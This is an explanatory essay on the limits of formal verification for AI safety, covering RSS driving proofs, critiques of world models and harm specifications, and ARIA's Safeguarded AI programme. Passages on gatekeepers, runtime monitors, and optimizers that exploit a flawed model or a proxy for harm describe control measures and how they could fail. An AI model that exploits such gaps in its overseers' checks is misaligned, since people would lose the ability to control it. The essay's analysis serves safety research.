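Under RSS, when the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, then must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. After stopping, it may not start again until the gap is safe. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction, like the proof for the ledger. The gap is safe when the car first sets off, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. The proof doesn't depend on how the software chooses its other manoeuvres, so the theorem also covers an optimizer designed to arrive as early as possible.

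*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. The researchers also translated their model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so they could compare the model with simulated cars.

### Never the cause of an accident

The proof depends on the assumption about B. If the front car brakes at 10 meters per second squared instead of 8, it stops after 20 meters instead of 25. If the rear car is following at the minimum distance and brakes no harder than it has to, it then needs five more meters to stop, so it hits the front car at about 23 km/h.

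The front car's braking ability is unknown to the rear car, so the safest choice would be to make B infinite, as if the front car could stop instantly. In the example, that raises the safe distance to 81.5 meters, and at any speed the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule, and that regulators should decide how hard a driver must expect others to brake.

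Even with perfect assumptions about braking, the rule for following another car doesn't cover being hit by someone else. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing that guarantees it won't be hit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that avoiding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot".

RSS therefore aims at a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. It defines "cause" by turning the legal duty of care into mathematics. A driver must respond properly to dangerous situations and allow for reasonable mistakes by others, but not for everything they might do. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, no collisions would happen. Until then, a passenger may be injured without the guarantee being broken.

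This is a sensible compromise with explicit tradeoffs. But a buyer who hears that a car is "provably safe" will probably think of the passenger's safety, not of who is to blame.

The planning rules also depend on the car sensing the road correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors separately, partly by using at least two independent systems to detect each object, but heavy rain could still make these systems fail together.

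### Is any model of the world accurate enough?

Cars on a road obey simple laws of motion, but most of the world is harder to describe. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Dickson adds that even complete rules would not be enough, because a proof about the real world also needs accurate data about its initial state, which would be very hard to get.

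Dalrymple and colleagues had replied in advance to several objections of this kind. One reply is to use conservative models. If a model can list everything a person might do, it doesn't have to predict what the person will do, and the verifier can check the specification against every item on the list. RSS works this way, as it assumes the front car may brake at any rate up to the limit B. The drawback, which RSS also shows, is that the system is allowed to do less as the list grows longer.

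Another reply is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in 1,000, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000 steps. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

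ε is hard to establish. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why in their criticism of simulators, which are a kind of world model. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. The program's developers then replace it with one that, once in 100 million times, does something strange that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the first program never provoked it.

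A model that is accurate for one strategy may therefore be wrong for another. This is a serious problem for a guarantee about optimizers, since an optimizer may choose a plan because its model overrates it. The bound is sound only if ε holds for whatever strategy the system uses, and data from earlier strategies alone can't show that.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this would require sufficiently accurate models of the world to be possible. This doesn't seem to show that a guarantee is possible, because a plan succeeds if the planner predicts one course of events well enough, while a guarantee has to cover every course of events the system might set off. The knowledge behind the plan may also be in a neural network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that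 it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both accurate and understandable.

Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions proved valuable for web encryption, but this doesn't show that a useful guarantee is achievable.

### Measuring less

The objection about initial conditions is strongest where the outcome depends on many details. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

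In a narrow domain, the measurements can be few and rough. The rule for following a car uses only two speeds and a distance. If each speed might be wrong by up to one meter per second, the designer can assume that the rear car is going 21 meters per second and the front car 19, which raises the safe distance in the example from 56.5 to about 66 meters. The proof then holds as long as the measurement errors stay within that bound.

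Omohundro, replying in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued, much as CSER had, that people can design systems so that their safety is provable. The designers of RSS did this by choosing rules that let each car deal with every other car separately, which keeps the calculations and the proof manageable. They note that if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a driver between two cars might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. But people can't redesign a human body or an economy to make a proof easier. Another commenter, a self-described "great proponent" of code that carries its own proof, still found the proposals that Dickson criticized "wildly unrealistic".

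A system can also check its model while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with what happens and handing control to a simpler backup when the two diverge. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, which can take more than switching it off, as with a car on a highway. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time, because a proof about one week has to cover less than a proof about ten years. Both measures help most when errors show up early and do little damage at first.

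### Specifying harm

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed.

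A measurable stand-in for harm could fail the same way the cleaning robot's proxy rewards do, so Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be highly accurate to withstand a strong optimizer.

One way around this is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognize a pedestrian in a picture. Another is to require something stricter than safety but easier to define, such as that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Like the other conservative methods, this stricter requirement rules out a lot of useful work.

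How hard it is to guarantee that a DNA synthesizer is safe depends on how the constraint is worded. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, building a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens doesn't require a complex specification. Its designers can have it check each order against a list, but the list won't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has added. Their paper also describes a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence that could help to produce something harmful, which requires a model of how molecular structure leads to disease.

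In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that biological proposals of this kind require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. The estimate is rhetorical, and faster AI research could shorten the wait, but scientists do lack this knowledge. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

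Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will also help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate definitions of harm give different results. People could then decide which result they prefer. This seems more promising than asking AI to translate a wish directly into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations often get the meaning wrong.

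### What the British programme is paying for

ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is testing these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

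The plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay a team to develop specialized AI for this work. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that to tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

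The programme now funds mathematical languages that can describe software, physical processes and chance in a single model. It also funds infrastructure for large numbers of AI agents to write and check proofs, ways for people to audit specifications, and research on whose risk preferences a specification should reflect. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, with power grids, transport and medical devices meant to follow as the tools improve.

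Ammann's plan sets out aims and reports no results from the programme's own applications. The programme ends in late 2027. The plan's evidence that verified systems can survive attack comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Testers in HACMS repeatedly attacked real machines, including a helicopter that carries people, and the verified components, including seL4, held up. In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

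*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a newer project that aims to build verified software for running language models. Requests from many customers run on the same chips, and the researchers want to prove properties that would keep one customer from reaching another's data or bringing down the service. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a study of a similarly limited question, whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components but not eliminate all risk.

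These goals are worthwhile, but they are mostly guarantees about computers. Even for AI agents that act through software, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that monitoring during use was the only approach shown to be deployed in production, and its guarantees cover one step or a few. In one study it discusses, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely.

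ARIA wrote in its call for cybersecurity projects, quoted in the Keystone paper, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs, but less clearly true of world models and specifications, because no checker can compare a world model with the world or a specification with what people want. Ammann lists how much the programme can gain from AI as an open question, because the gain still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.
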